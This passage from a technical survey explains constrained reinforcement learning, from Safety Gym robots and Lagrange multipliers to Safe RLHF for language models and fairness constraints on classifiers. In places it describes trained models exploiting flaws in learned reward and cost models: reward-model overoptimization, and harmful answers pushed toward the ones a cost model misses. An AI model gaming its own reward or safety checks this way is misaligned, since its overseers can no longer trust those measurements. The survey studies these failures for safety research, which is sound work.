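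This bound is lowest at λ = 6, where it equals 5.8. A robot that must always take the same route can earn at most 4, which leaves a gap of 1.8. A robot that may randomize can earn 5.8, which leaves no gap.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy strictly satisfies every constraint. Any weighted average of two policies' state-action visit frequencies is achieved by some third policy. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the constraint limits, even though reward is not concave in the policy. Altman had already shown in 1998 that, under certain conditions, problems with countably many states have no duality gap. Paternain and colleagues covered continuous states and also showed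 that restricting the policy to a neural network changes this result little if the network can approximate any policy closely. However, finding the dual's value requires solving a reinforcement learning problem exactly for each choice of penalty weights on the constraints, which they acknowledge is intractable in general.

Even the correct weighting of the constraints against the objective may not determine the correct policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in the space between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the three goals guarantees that an agent will learn to choose this way.

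Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a policy that responds to the Lagrange multiplier, and they keep updating the multiplier after training. In the route example, each fast trip raises the multiplier by 0.7η and each slow trip lowers it by 0.3η, where η is the step size. The multiplier hovers around 6, and the robot takes the fast route on three trips in ten. They proved that under standard assumptions an agent run this way meets its limits on average in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward. A developer who stops training and deploys the latest policy has no such guarantee.

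### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced a set of simulated tasks for comparing constrained methods and argued that constraints suit safety better than ordinary rewards. In its example, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fixed fine for each collision, so reckless driving can be profitable if trips pay well enough. With a constraint, the designer would instead set an acceptable collision rate, like the solvent plant's permit, and the algorithm would set the fine.

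*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the accompanying paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives further arguments. A designer cannot check before training which penalty will produce a required level of safety, and a penalty that works by the end of training may still allow too much harm during it. More caution also tends to bring no useful benefit beyond some point, and a constraint can set its limit there. The first argument is the strongest, because the 2017 experiments had shown how narrow the range of workable penalties can be. But a designer still has to choose the limit, such as how many collisions are acceptable, because the mathematics does not determine it.

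Safety Gym has three robots: Point, which moves in a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot can be set to reach a series of goals, press the correct buttons or push a box to a target. Every combination of robot and task has two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 constrained tasks. Nine more tasks without constraints help developers debug their programs. The obstacles include danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Their layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot cannot memorize a safe path.

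The cost is 1 for each time step with any unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. They tested two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each with and without a Lagrange multiplier, along with CPO. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks relative to plain PPO, which scores 1 on each measure. "Excess cost" is the amount above the limit at the end of training, and "training cost" is the average over the whole run.

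| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier methods removed nearly all the excess cost, while CPO removed only about 40% of it. This contradicted the 2017 result, although Achiam was a lead author of both papers. Ray and colleagues acknowledged the contradiction, blamed errors in CPO's approximations, and suggested that the new tasks were harder. They had also left out a safety margin that CPO used in 2017, an extra cost based on the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state. The comparison used three runs per task and hand-tuned settings, so it does not show the best that any of the methods can do.

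The multiplier methods earned much less reward. TRPO with a multiplier earned 57% of the reward of PPO without one on the Point tasks, 37% on the Car tasks and 5% on the Doggo tasks, where PPO with a multiplier earned none. Doggo could learn to walk when costs were not limited, and the algorithms could satisfy the limit with simpler robots, but none of them could train Doggo to walk while satisfying it.

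### Steadier multipliers and later benchmarks

Ordinary multiplier updates tend to make costs oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced this to the way the multiplier accumulates past violations, which control engineers call integral control. The price becomes high enough only after costs have exceeded the limit for some time, and it stays high after they fall. Stooke and colleagues added the other two terms of a PID controller, a standard device in engineering:

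λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost).

The designer chooses the three K's. With K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.1, a cost 20 above the limit adds 0.2 to the Lagrange multiplier through the accumulated term and 2 through the immediate one. The immediate term's contribution disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit. The last term raises the multiplier while costs are still climbing, before they reach the limit.

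On four Safety Gym tasks, the proportional term reduced violations for a wide range of the integral gain K_I. A very large K_I also stopped the oscillations, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the robot's reward. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results on the benchmark at the time. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning, so the advantage probably depends on the task.

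OpenAI no longer develops Safety Gym, and its entry in the software directory SourcePulse, *safety-gym*, lists the code as archived. Researchers at Peking University released a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, in 2023. The thesis *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* proposes another set of tasks, safe-control-gym, which also includes conventional control methods.

Researchers have continued to use CPO despite its poor results in 2019. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) applies it to an engineering problem and repeats the 2017 claim that it generally outperforms multiplier methods. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (January 2026) also builds on CPO's update. The vocabulary of constrained optimization now appears in work on AI agents built from language models, too. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues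 (2026) list constrained optimization among the ways to make such agents safer and recommend measuring how often they violate constraints. This is only weak evidence that developers have adopted the method, because they can measure violations without training an agent under a constraint.

### What a limit on the average permits

A limit on expected cost does not distinguish between frequent small harms and rare disasters. The delivery robot's budget of 0.3 allows a cost of 1 on 30% of trips or a cost of 300 on one trip in a thousand. *Saute RL* shows how far the cost of a single episode can exceed the average. The table gives the costs per episode for a simulated car during training. One episode in ten cost more than the figure in the third column, and one in a hundred cost more than the figure in the last.

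| Method | Average | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Limit on CVaR | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The PID multiplier gave a lower average than training without a constraint, but its worst episodes were worse. Limiting CVaR, the average over the worst cases, helped much more, and *TRC* (2023) builds such a limit into an algorithm similar to CPO. Sauté gives the agent its remaining budget for the current episode and penalizes it heavily once the budget is gone. Even Sauté's figures are consistent with rare accidents, since an average of 0.22 with at least 99% of episodes at zero means the remaining episodes averaged at least 22. All the methods did about equally well on the driving task itself.

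The objection therefore applies to the standard formulation, but not to constraints in general. Stricter limits exist, but they require more data about bad outcomes, which are rare by design, and a cost that reflects severity. Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to each step of unsafe contact, whether the robot brushes a vase or crashes into a pillar.

### Breaking limits while learning

An agent that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes before it can learn to avoid them. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that standard methods that learn only from fresh experience must keep having unsafe encounters. These encounters do no harm in a simulator, but the researchers expected more training to take place in the real world, especially where AI systems interact with people.

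One way to avoid violating a constraint is to aim below the limit. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) tightens the constraint by a small margin to absorb errors in learning. The multiplier can be used to calculate how much reward this sacrifices. With a multiplier of 6, the delivery robot loses 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 in reward if it aims for 0.25 instead of 0.3. The margin applies only to the expected cost, so individual trips can still exceed the limit.

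Preventing individual accidents requires a safeguard that acts before the robot does. Gal Dalal and colleagues (2018) replaced each proposed action with the closest one they predicted to be safe, and William Saunders and colleagues (2017) had people override dangerous actions. These safeguards need good predictions of danger or constant human attention. For factory robots, OpenAI suggests a barrier or an automatic shutdown when someone comes near, which may be simpler. For physical machines, it is probably best to use a constrained MDP for training in simulation and to keep such safeguards in place afterwards.

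### Who writes the cost function

How well a constraint works depends on how its cost is defined. If the delivery robot's cost counts collisions but not near misses, the robot may learn to pass within a centimetre of people. Critics therefore say that constrained reinforcement learning moves the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost, without solving it.

Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn the cost from human judgments, as they already learn rewards. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do makes both easier to learn. A rule against hitting people applies whichever product the agent is assembling, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in learning to assemble another. The conjecture is plausible, but they offered no experiment to support it.

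Most of the objection still applies to a learned cost, which can also be wrong, and an agent under pressure to earn reward will tend to find the cases it misses. Constraints still have a practical advantage, because developers can collect judgments about harm separately and tighten the limit without relearning the reward. In 2019 OpenAI listed combining constraints with learned preferences as an open problem, and researchers have since tried it on language models.

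## Training language models for helpfulness under a limit on harm

In ordinary RLHF, an annotator who compares two answers gives a single overall preference. Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer, and one answer is a detailed guide while the other is a refusal. The guide is more helpful but also more harmful. The annotator has to decide how much weight to give helpfulness and harm, and the reward model learns a blend of thousands of these private decisions.

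In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University separated judgments of helpfulness from judgments of harmlessness and treated harmlessness as a constraint. They describe their method as the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. They draw explicitly on optimization research, citing Altman's book for the constrained MDP and Dimitri Bertsekas's textbook on nonlinear programming for the multiplier method.

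### Separate labels and separate scorers

One round of Safe RLHF goes as follows:

1. The current model writes three to six answers to each prompt.
2. Annotators mark each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm.
3. Annotators compare the answers in pairs, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
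4. The researchers train a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the average reward while keeping the average cost under a limit.

Annotators agreed with each other somewhat more often when they judged helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) separately than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

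The cost model needs the safety labels because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. If every score rose by 5, all the comparisons would stay the same, so a rule like "the average cost must stay below zero" would have no fixed meaning. Dai and colleagues therefore added the term −log σ(s × C) to the training loss for each answer, where C is the answer's cost and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. This pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. It also makes σ(C) a rough estimate of the probability that an answer is unsafe, so a cost of −3 corresponds to about 5%.

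### Moving the price during training

The researchers wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they instead set a limit τ on the average cost. They set τ to 0 in the first round and to −3 in the later two.

Training alternates between the language model and the multiplier λ. The language model takes a step that increases

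(R − λC) / (1 + λ),

where R is the reward model's score, along with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Dividing by 1 + λ stops the steps from growing when λ is large. Then the multiplier changes:

ln λ ← ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − τ).

Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. If λ = 1, α = 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, one update multiplies λ by e^0.08, or about 1.08.

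### The Beaver models

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that followed instructions but readily gave harmful answers. Three rounds of training produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. From the second round on, the researchers also searched by hand for prompts that exposed the latest model's weaknesses and added them to the training set.

Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In human comparisons, Beaver-v3 gained 364 Elo points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons between the two. Ordinary RLHF, using one overall preference for each pair of first-round answers, also made the model more helpful but reduced harm much less.

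These effects are large, and human judges confirmed them. However, the evaluation prompts were similar to the training prompts, and a tenth of each round of manual attacks went into the evaluation set. The results are therefore stronger evidence about familiar kinds of harmful requests than about new attacks.

Later results with the method on other models have been mixed. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and found that it gave the best trade-off of all the methods tested, including the paper's own. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Llama3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and found that the model became less safe on all seven safety benchmarks. The share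 of successful attacks rose from 7.5% to 41.3% on HarmBench and from 2.0% to 16.3% on JailbreakBench.

Niu and colleagues were testing a rival method, and poor settings may explain part of the damage. But the damage may also have a mathematical cause, because training doesn't reward a model for being safer than the limit. If the model starts well below the limit, the multiplier shrinks, and training can make the model more harmful, up to the limit, in order to make it more helpful. To avoid this, a developer has to set the limit no higher than the model's current level of harm.

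Niu and colleagues swap the objective and the constraint, making the model as safe as possible subject to a limit on how much its general ability may fall. To stay near that limit, they restrict each safety update to directions that barely change how the network processes a sample of general tasks.

### One variable instead of billions

RLHF usually subtracts β times the KL divergence from the starting model. With this penalty, the constrained problem has an exact solution, provided the model could assign any probability to any answer. Let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y under the starting model and π(y) its probability after training. For a given multiplier, the goal is to maximize

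Σ π(y) [R(y) − λC(y)] − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain. So R(y) − λC(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^((R(y) − λC(y))/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training tilts the original probabilities towards answers with a high reward net of the charge for harm. Substituting this back leaves a dual problem with one variable, to minimize over λ ≥ 0

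β × ln(Z) + λτ,

with the first term averaged over prompts. Chittepu and colleagues show that the slope of this function is the limit minus the average cost at price λ. The average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the price at which it equals the limit.

For example, take β = 1 and one prompt with three answers that the starting model finds equally likely. Their rewards and costs are (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), so only the most helpful answer is harmful. For an average cost of 0.2, the harmful answer must have a probability of 20%:

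e^(2 − λ) / (e^(2 − λ) + e + 1) = 0.2.

This gives e^(2 − λ) = 0.93 and λ = 2.07. The table shows how the probabilities change with the price.

| λ | Answer (2, 1) | Answer (1, 0) | Answer (0, 0) | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.42 | 1.27 |
| 2.07 | 20% | 58% | 22% | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1% | 72% | 27% | 0.01 | 0.75 |

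In the solvent plant and delivery robot examples, the best plan jumped from one extreme to the other as the Lagrange multiplier crossed a single value. Here the best policy changes smoothly with the multiplier because the KL penalty makes the objective curved. Each value of the multiplier has exactly one best policy, so the right value also determines the right policy.

A fixed penalty of 2.07 would therefore lead to the same model as the constraint. One of the main experiments in *Safe RLHF* compared the method with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. In the ideal problem, some weight should have matched it. The experiment tested no weights between 1 and 2 or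 between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have closed the gap. In practice, the multiplier has the advantage of finding the weight within one training run, while a search needs a run for every candidate.

### Finding the price before training, or without it

The dual problem involves only the starting model's answers, so a developer can solve it before any training. Xinmeng Huang and co-workers (2024) did this, then trained the model once with the resulting weight on harm. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that a real network may be unable to reach the ideal probabilities, and the weight that suits the ideal policy may then be wrong for the network.

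Chittepu and colleagues do not change the model's weights. They sample several answers to each of a small set of prompts, score them with the reward and cost models, and find λ by binary search. For each user request, the model writes several answers and the system returns the one with the highest R − λC. This only approximates the tilted probabilities, but changing the limit requires only a new search for λ.

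For Chittepu and colleagues' Llama model, the search gave λ = 0.6. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than the limit required. Fine-tuning with Safe RLHF still did better. When GPT-4o mini rated the answers in place of the learned scorers, changing λ made hardly any difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, which had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scorers. That explanation is reasonable, but λ may also mostly change features that affect only the learned scorers' ratings.

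The paper also proves that the estimated λ approaches the true value as the number of sampled answers grows, but the bound is extremely loose. Even with rewards and costs between −1 and 1, β = 1 and a search up to λ = 2, the bound is informative only with billions of samples per prompt. The experiments are much better evidence that the search works.

### Multipliers that circle the answer

Training that updates the language model and the multiplier at the same time may never converge. For example, suppose one player adjusts x to raise the product xy, and another adjusts y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both move at once with step size α, x becomes x + αy and y becomes y − αx. The squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of 1 + α² in every round, so the point (x, y) spirals outwards. The average over all rounds may still be close to the solution, but, as with the simulated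 robots, that does not help a developer who deploys the last version.

Li and colleagues use optimistic updates, which anticipate the other side's next move. In their experiments, if harm exceeds the limit by g now and exceeded it by g′ in the previous round, the update to the multiplier λ uses 2g − g′. When the excess falls from 5 to 3, the update uses 1 instead of 3, so the multiplier starts rising more slowly before harm has fallen to the limit. Over many rounds, these updates add up to the accumulated excess plus the latest excess. These are the integral and proportional terms of the PID controller that Stooke and colleagues used for simulated robots, here applied to the logarithm of λ.

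They proved that with optimistic updates the last version of the policy converges to the best policy in the ideal problem, and to one near it when the policy is a neural network. They then trained Alpaca-7B with the Beaver reward and cost models. Optimistic training met the safety limit, while standard training ended with worse safety. But they had deliberately chosen steps large enough to destabilize the standard method. The multiplier's step was 0.5, compared with 0.04 in the later Beaver rounds. The experiment shows that optimistic updates tolerate bad settings, but not whether they beat a well-tuned standard method.

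### The case for a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, propose dropping the moving multiplier. They maximize

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − τ),

with λ fixed in advance. Unlike the fixed penalties discussed so far, this one charges only for harm above the limit. In the solvent plant, it would mean a charge of, say, $1,100 for each kilogram beyond 18 and nothing for the first 18. Every kilogram up to 18 then adds $1,000 of profit, and every further one loses $100, so the best plan is 4 and 6 tonnes, exactly as under the permit. Any charge above $1,000 gives the same plan. In the example with three answers, any weight above 2.07 gives an average cost of exactly 0.2.

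So the designer still sets the limit, and the penalty weight only has to be high enough. Pandit and colleagues prove a version of this that doesn't require knowing the multiplier. If rewards lie between 0 and some maximum M, a weight of M/ε keeps the excess over the limit at or below ε, because the penalty for a larger excess would be greater than M, the largest possible gain in reward.

This is a real simplification, but the theorem describes the exact optimum, which training may not reach. A high weight also makes training abrupt, because harm has no influence just below the limit and a very strong influence just above it. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate weight after trying several, so some trial and error remains. They also acknowledge that their limit, like the one in *Safe RLHF*, applies only to average harm.

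In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their model beat Safe RLHF with win rates of 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half a win. But they had replaced both the multiplier and the cost model, so this comparison does not show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

### When the cost model is wrong

They have more evidence for their criticism of the cost model. Five answers to a prompt provide five safety labels but ten comparisons. A comparison between two safe answers pushes up the cost of the slightly worse one, and enough comparisons can raise it above zero, where the answer counts as harmful. The Safe RLHF cost model also reacted to alarming words. One answer it classified as unsafe told a novelist to call a locksmith. Another refused to help someone steal government data and called the idea "dangerous and unethical".

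Safe RLHF's own cost model classified 94 of 1,000 Safe RLHF answers as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. This gap is suspiciously large, because the same kind of model had classified about 86% of answers correctly in tests by Dai and colleagues. A stricter standard or an unsuitable threshold probably explains part of the gap.

False alarms from the cost model make a language model less helpful, but missed harms are more dangerous, because training makes the answers that contain them more likely. Suppose the earlier example had a fourth answer, as helpful and as harmful as the first, and the cost model wrongly gave it a cost of 0. With no constraint, 80% of answers would be harmful. With a limit of 0.2, the measured cost would fall to 0.2, but 73% of answers would still be harmful, because most of the probability would move to the answer whose harm the cost model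 misses. Raising λ further could not bring the share below 67%. This is a case of the optimizer's curse, in which choosing options by their scores also favours those whose scores are too good.

*Safe RLHF* addressed this by collecting new answers and labels in each round, so that the next cost model could learn from the last one's failures. Beaver-v3's 2.45% rate of harmful responses is encouraging because people, rather than the cost model, judged the responses. The remedy works only for harm that annotators recognize and that comes up in the prompts they see.

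Optimizing a reward model too far can make a language model's replies worse, and constraints can help. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations with two automatic rewards. One measured the overlap in wording with a reference reply, and the other checked whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. As either reward rose, a separate measure of quality improved at first and then declined. They called these turning points "proxy points" and found that the best pair of values for the two rewards differed from the turning points of each reward alone.

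Their method uses the proxy points as constraints. One version keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. If a reward exceeds its proxy point, its multiplier can turn negative and push the reward back down. They cite Everett's 1963 paper and Altman's book for the technique. They report that constrained training improved the quality measure, but that measure was an average of other automatic metrics, used in place of human ratings. The method also needs a trusted measure to locate the proxy points, and developers lack one for subtle kinds of harm.

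### Averages, tails and single answers

Suppose 90% of a model's answers have a cost of −4 and the other 10% have a cost of 6, which corresponds to almost certain harm under the cost model. The average cost is −3, so this model would meet the limit set for Beaver-v3. A limit of zero on the CVaR of the worst 10% of answers would rule it out, since those answers have an average cost of 6.

Researchers have tightened the limit in several ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even its average limit. It instead trains the model against a stricter limit, then tests it on held-out data and accepts it only if the upper end of a confidence interval for its average cost lies below the real limit. If 1,000 test answers had an average cost of −3.1 and a standard deviation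 of 4, the model would fail a limit of −3 at 95% confidence, because the upper bound would be about −2.9. Another method, by some of the same researchers, constrains the whole distribution of costs, including its tail.

The strictest version limits the harm in every answer. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Sauté method from simulated control. The budget covers the tokens of one answer, and the penalty for exhausting it is infinite. A policy with any chance of exhausting the budget therefore has an infinite expected penalty, so if some policy has a finite expected penalty, the best policy stays within budget with probability 1.

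The guarantee holds for an ideal search, but a working system can't search all possible answers or use an infinite penalty. Ji and colleagues' system, InferenceGuard, extends several partial answers at a time and keeps the most promising, using a small network to predict whether each will stay within budget. With a budget of 10, it kept 91.04% of answers within the limit for Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and all of them for Beaver-v3. Methods that used a multiplier instead had a reasonable average cost but exceeded the limit on individual answers. The cost model also determines what counts as safe, so any errors in it carry over to the guarantee. Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attacks on the model to future work.

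Harm can also build up over a conversation, but *Safe RLHF* considered one answer at a time. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) models a continuing series of exchanges as a constrained MDP and proves that its algorithms converge without a separate reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026) notes that such methods run altered versions of the model to collect feedback. Its method requires every version run during training to satisfy the limits on harm, which matters if the people giving feedback are real users.

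### What leading developers have published

Most of this research uses models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and some uses far smaller ones. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, tests the constrained objective on a model with 70 million parameters, using a single graphics card. Leading developers have described other methods for handling the conflict between helpfulness and safety in their own models.

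Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models for Llama 2 in 2023, much as Safe RLHF does. Training used the safety score for kinds of prompts likely to draw unsafe answers and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. An answer that scored 0.1 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness therefore earned a reward of 0.1. Because the rule applies to each answer separately, it is closer to a limit on single answers than to a limit on their average. But it only changes what training rewards, so it doesn't guarantee any limit on how often unsafe answers occur.

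In 2024, OpenAI described rule-based rewards, which work as a fixed penalty. A language model checks each answer against simple statements, such as "the answer refuses" or "the answer lectures the user", and OpenAI adds a weighted sum of the results to the helpfulness reward during training. OpenAI fitted the weights beforehand, rather than guessing them, so that good answers would score above bad ones in a set of examples.

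In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, a language model compares answers according to written principles. The method trains a single preference model on these judgments of harmlessness and on human judgments of helpfulness. The balance between the two depends on the mix of data, and no explicit number represents it. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 includes a short list of "hard constraints", actions that Claude should never take whatever the instructions. They resemble constraints in operations research because no benefit can outweigh them, but they are written rules and don't set a numerical limit on harm.

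None of these three methods sets a limit on average harm and adjusts the weight of a penalty for harm until the model meets that limit. Developers may have changed their training since publishing these methods.

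## Fairness written as a constraint on a classifier

A fairness constraint limits how differently a classifier may treat one group of people from others, whereas a limit on a robot's collisions or a chatbot's harmful answers caps a total. Worst-group training has a related aim, but it only raises the model's score on the group it serves worst and doesn't require the model to treat groups alike.

Suppose a bank trains a classifier to approve or refuse loans. Let A be an applicant's group, let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise, and let h be 1 if the classifier approves. Researchers often use two definitions of fairness:

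- Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group: P(h = 1 | A = a) = P(h = 1) for every group a.
- Equalized odds requires the same approval rate in every group among people who would repay, and also among people who would not: P(h = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(h = 1 | Y = y) for every a and y.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes demographic parity as a stronger version of the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline. Under that rule, the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. In practice, a designer allows some slack by replacing each equation with two inequalities, which together keep a group's rate within ε of the overall rate.

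A perfect classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still violate demographic parity. Suppose each group has 100 loan applicants, of whom 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. A classifier that approves exactly those 90 people satisfies equalized odds, but it approves 60% of one group and 30% of the other. To approve 45% of each group, it must refuse 15 people who would repay and approve 15 who would not, which lowers its accuracy to 85%. Demographic parity also permits a classifier that selects accurately in one group and at random in the other, as long as the approval rates match.

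### Criteria that cannot all hold

A third criterion, predictive parity, requires approved applicants to repay at the same rate in every group. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, known as its base rate. If the bank approves a fraction t of the people who would repay and a fraction f of those who would not, then

approval rate = pt + (1 − p)f,

share of approved applicants who repay = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

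Equalized odds makes t and f the same for both groups, but p still differs. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the bank approves 56% of the first group, of whom 86% repay, and 38% of the second, of whom 63% repay. The approval rates can match only if t = f, which makes the decision independent of repayment. But then the share of approved applicants who repay is p, which differs between the groups. So no classifier that approves anyone can meet all three criteria when base rates differ. Jon Kleinberg and co-workers published a related result for risk scores in 2017.

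An optimization problem with conflicting constraints is infeasible. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees become vacuous if a user imposes contradictory definitions of fairness. The mathematics can expose the conflict, but people still have to decide which criterion matters most for loans, bail or hiring.

### A game between a learner and prices

Agarwal and colleagues look for the classifier with the lowest error that keeps every gap within its limit. They attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint and treat the problem as a game. A learner picks a classifier to minimize its error plus the multipliers times the violations. An opponent picks the multipliers, which may add up to at most B, to maximize the same quantity. The algorithm repeats these steps:

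1. The opponent sets the multipliers, giving more of its budget B to constraints with larger accumulated violations.
2. The program turns the multipliers into a cost for each possible decision on each training example.
3. A standard learning algorithm trains a classifier that minimizes the total cost.
4. The program measures how far this classifier exceeds each limit and adds the result to the running totals.
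5. If neither player could gain more than a small amount by departing from its average play so far, the program stops and returns all the classifiers it has trained. To make a decision, it picks one of them at random.

The second step builds the fairness requirement into ordinary training. Suppose the two groups are equally large, the classifier approves the first too often, and the multiplier on that constraint is 0.1. The formula for demographic parity then adds 0.1 to the penalty for approving anyone in the first group and subtracts 0.1 in the second. This is equivalent to giving people in the first group a weight of 1.1 if they defaulted and 0.9 if they repaid, and reversing these weights in the second. Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can therefore be used without being modified to handle groups or fairness.

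The researchers tested the method on four datasets about income, repeat offending, bar exams and occupations. They compared it with three older techniques that change the training data or adjust a finished classifier. The method generally matched or beat them. Nearly all the methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger on Dutch census data about who holds a prestigious job.

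### Why the answer is a mixture

Suppose the algorithm has found two classifiers that both favour the same group. One has an accuracy of 0.90 and a gap of 0.20 between the groups' approval rates, and the other has an accuracy of 0.84 and a gap of 0.02. The designer allows a gap of 0.05. If the system uses the first classifier for a fraction w of its decisions, the gap is

0.20w + 0.02(1 − w) = 0.05,

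which gives w = 1/6. The accuracy is 0.84 + 0.06/6 = 0.85. Without randomizing, the designer would have to use the second classifier alone, with an accuracy of 0.84. The multiplier is 1/3, since allowing another 0.03 of gap would raise accuracy by 0.01.

Randomizing makes the problem linear, as it did for the delivery robot, so the game has a solution even when the underlying classifiers are neural networks. But it also means that two applicants with identical files can get different answers, which many people would call unfair. Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer an alternative that tries a grid of multiplier values and keeps the single classifier that best balances accuracy and fairness. On new data, this classifier performed about as well as the randomized one. With two groups, demographic parity requires searching along only one dimension, but equalized odds with four groups requires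 six, which they consider impractical.

### Constraints without a slope

Neural networks learn by following gradients, but approval rates don't have useful ones. A tiny change in the network's parameters usually changes no decisions, so the approval rate stays flat until someone's score crosses the threshold, and then it jumps.

Zafar and co-workers avoided the problem in *Fairness Constraints* (2015) by instead limiting the covariance between group membership and an applicant's signed distance from the decision boundary. For linear classifiers, this makes the constraint convex, so standard solvers can handle it. They also proposed the reverse problem, in which the designer limits the loss of accuracy and makes the classifier as fair as possible, which corresponds to the "business necessity" clause in US discrimination doctrine.

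The covariance can be zero even when the groups' approval rates differ widely, though. If four people in one group have distances of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four in another have −1, −1, −1 and 3, both averages are zero and so is the covariance. Yet the classifier approves 75% of the first group and 25% of the second.

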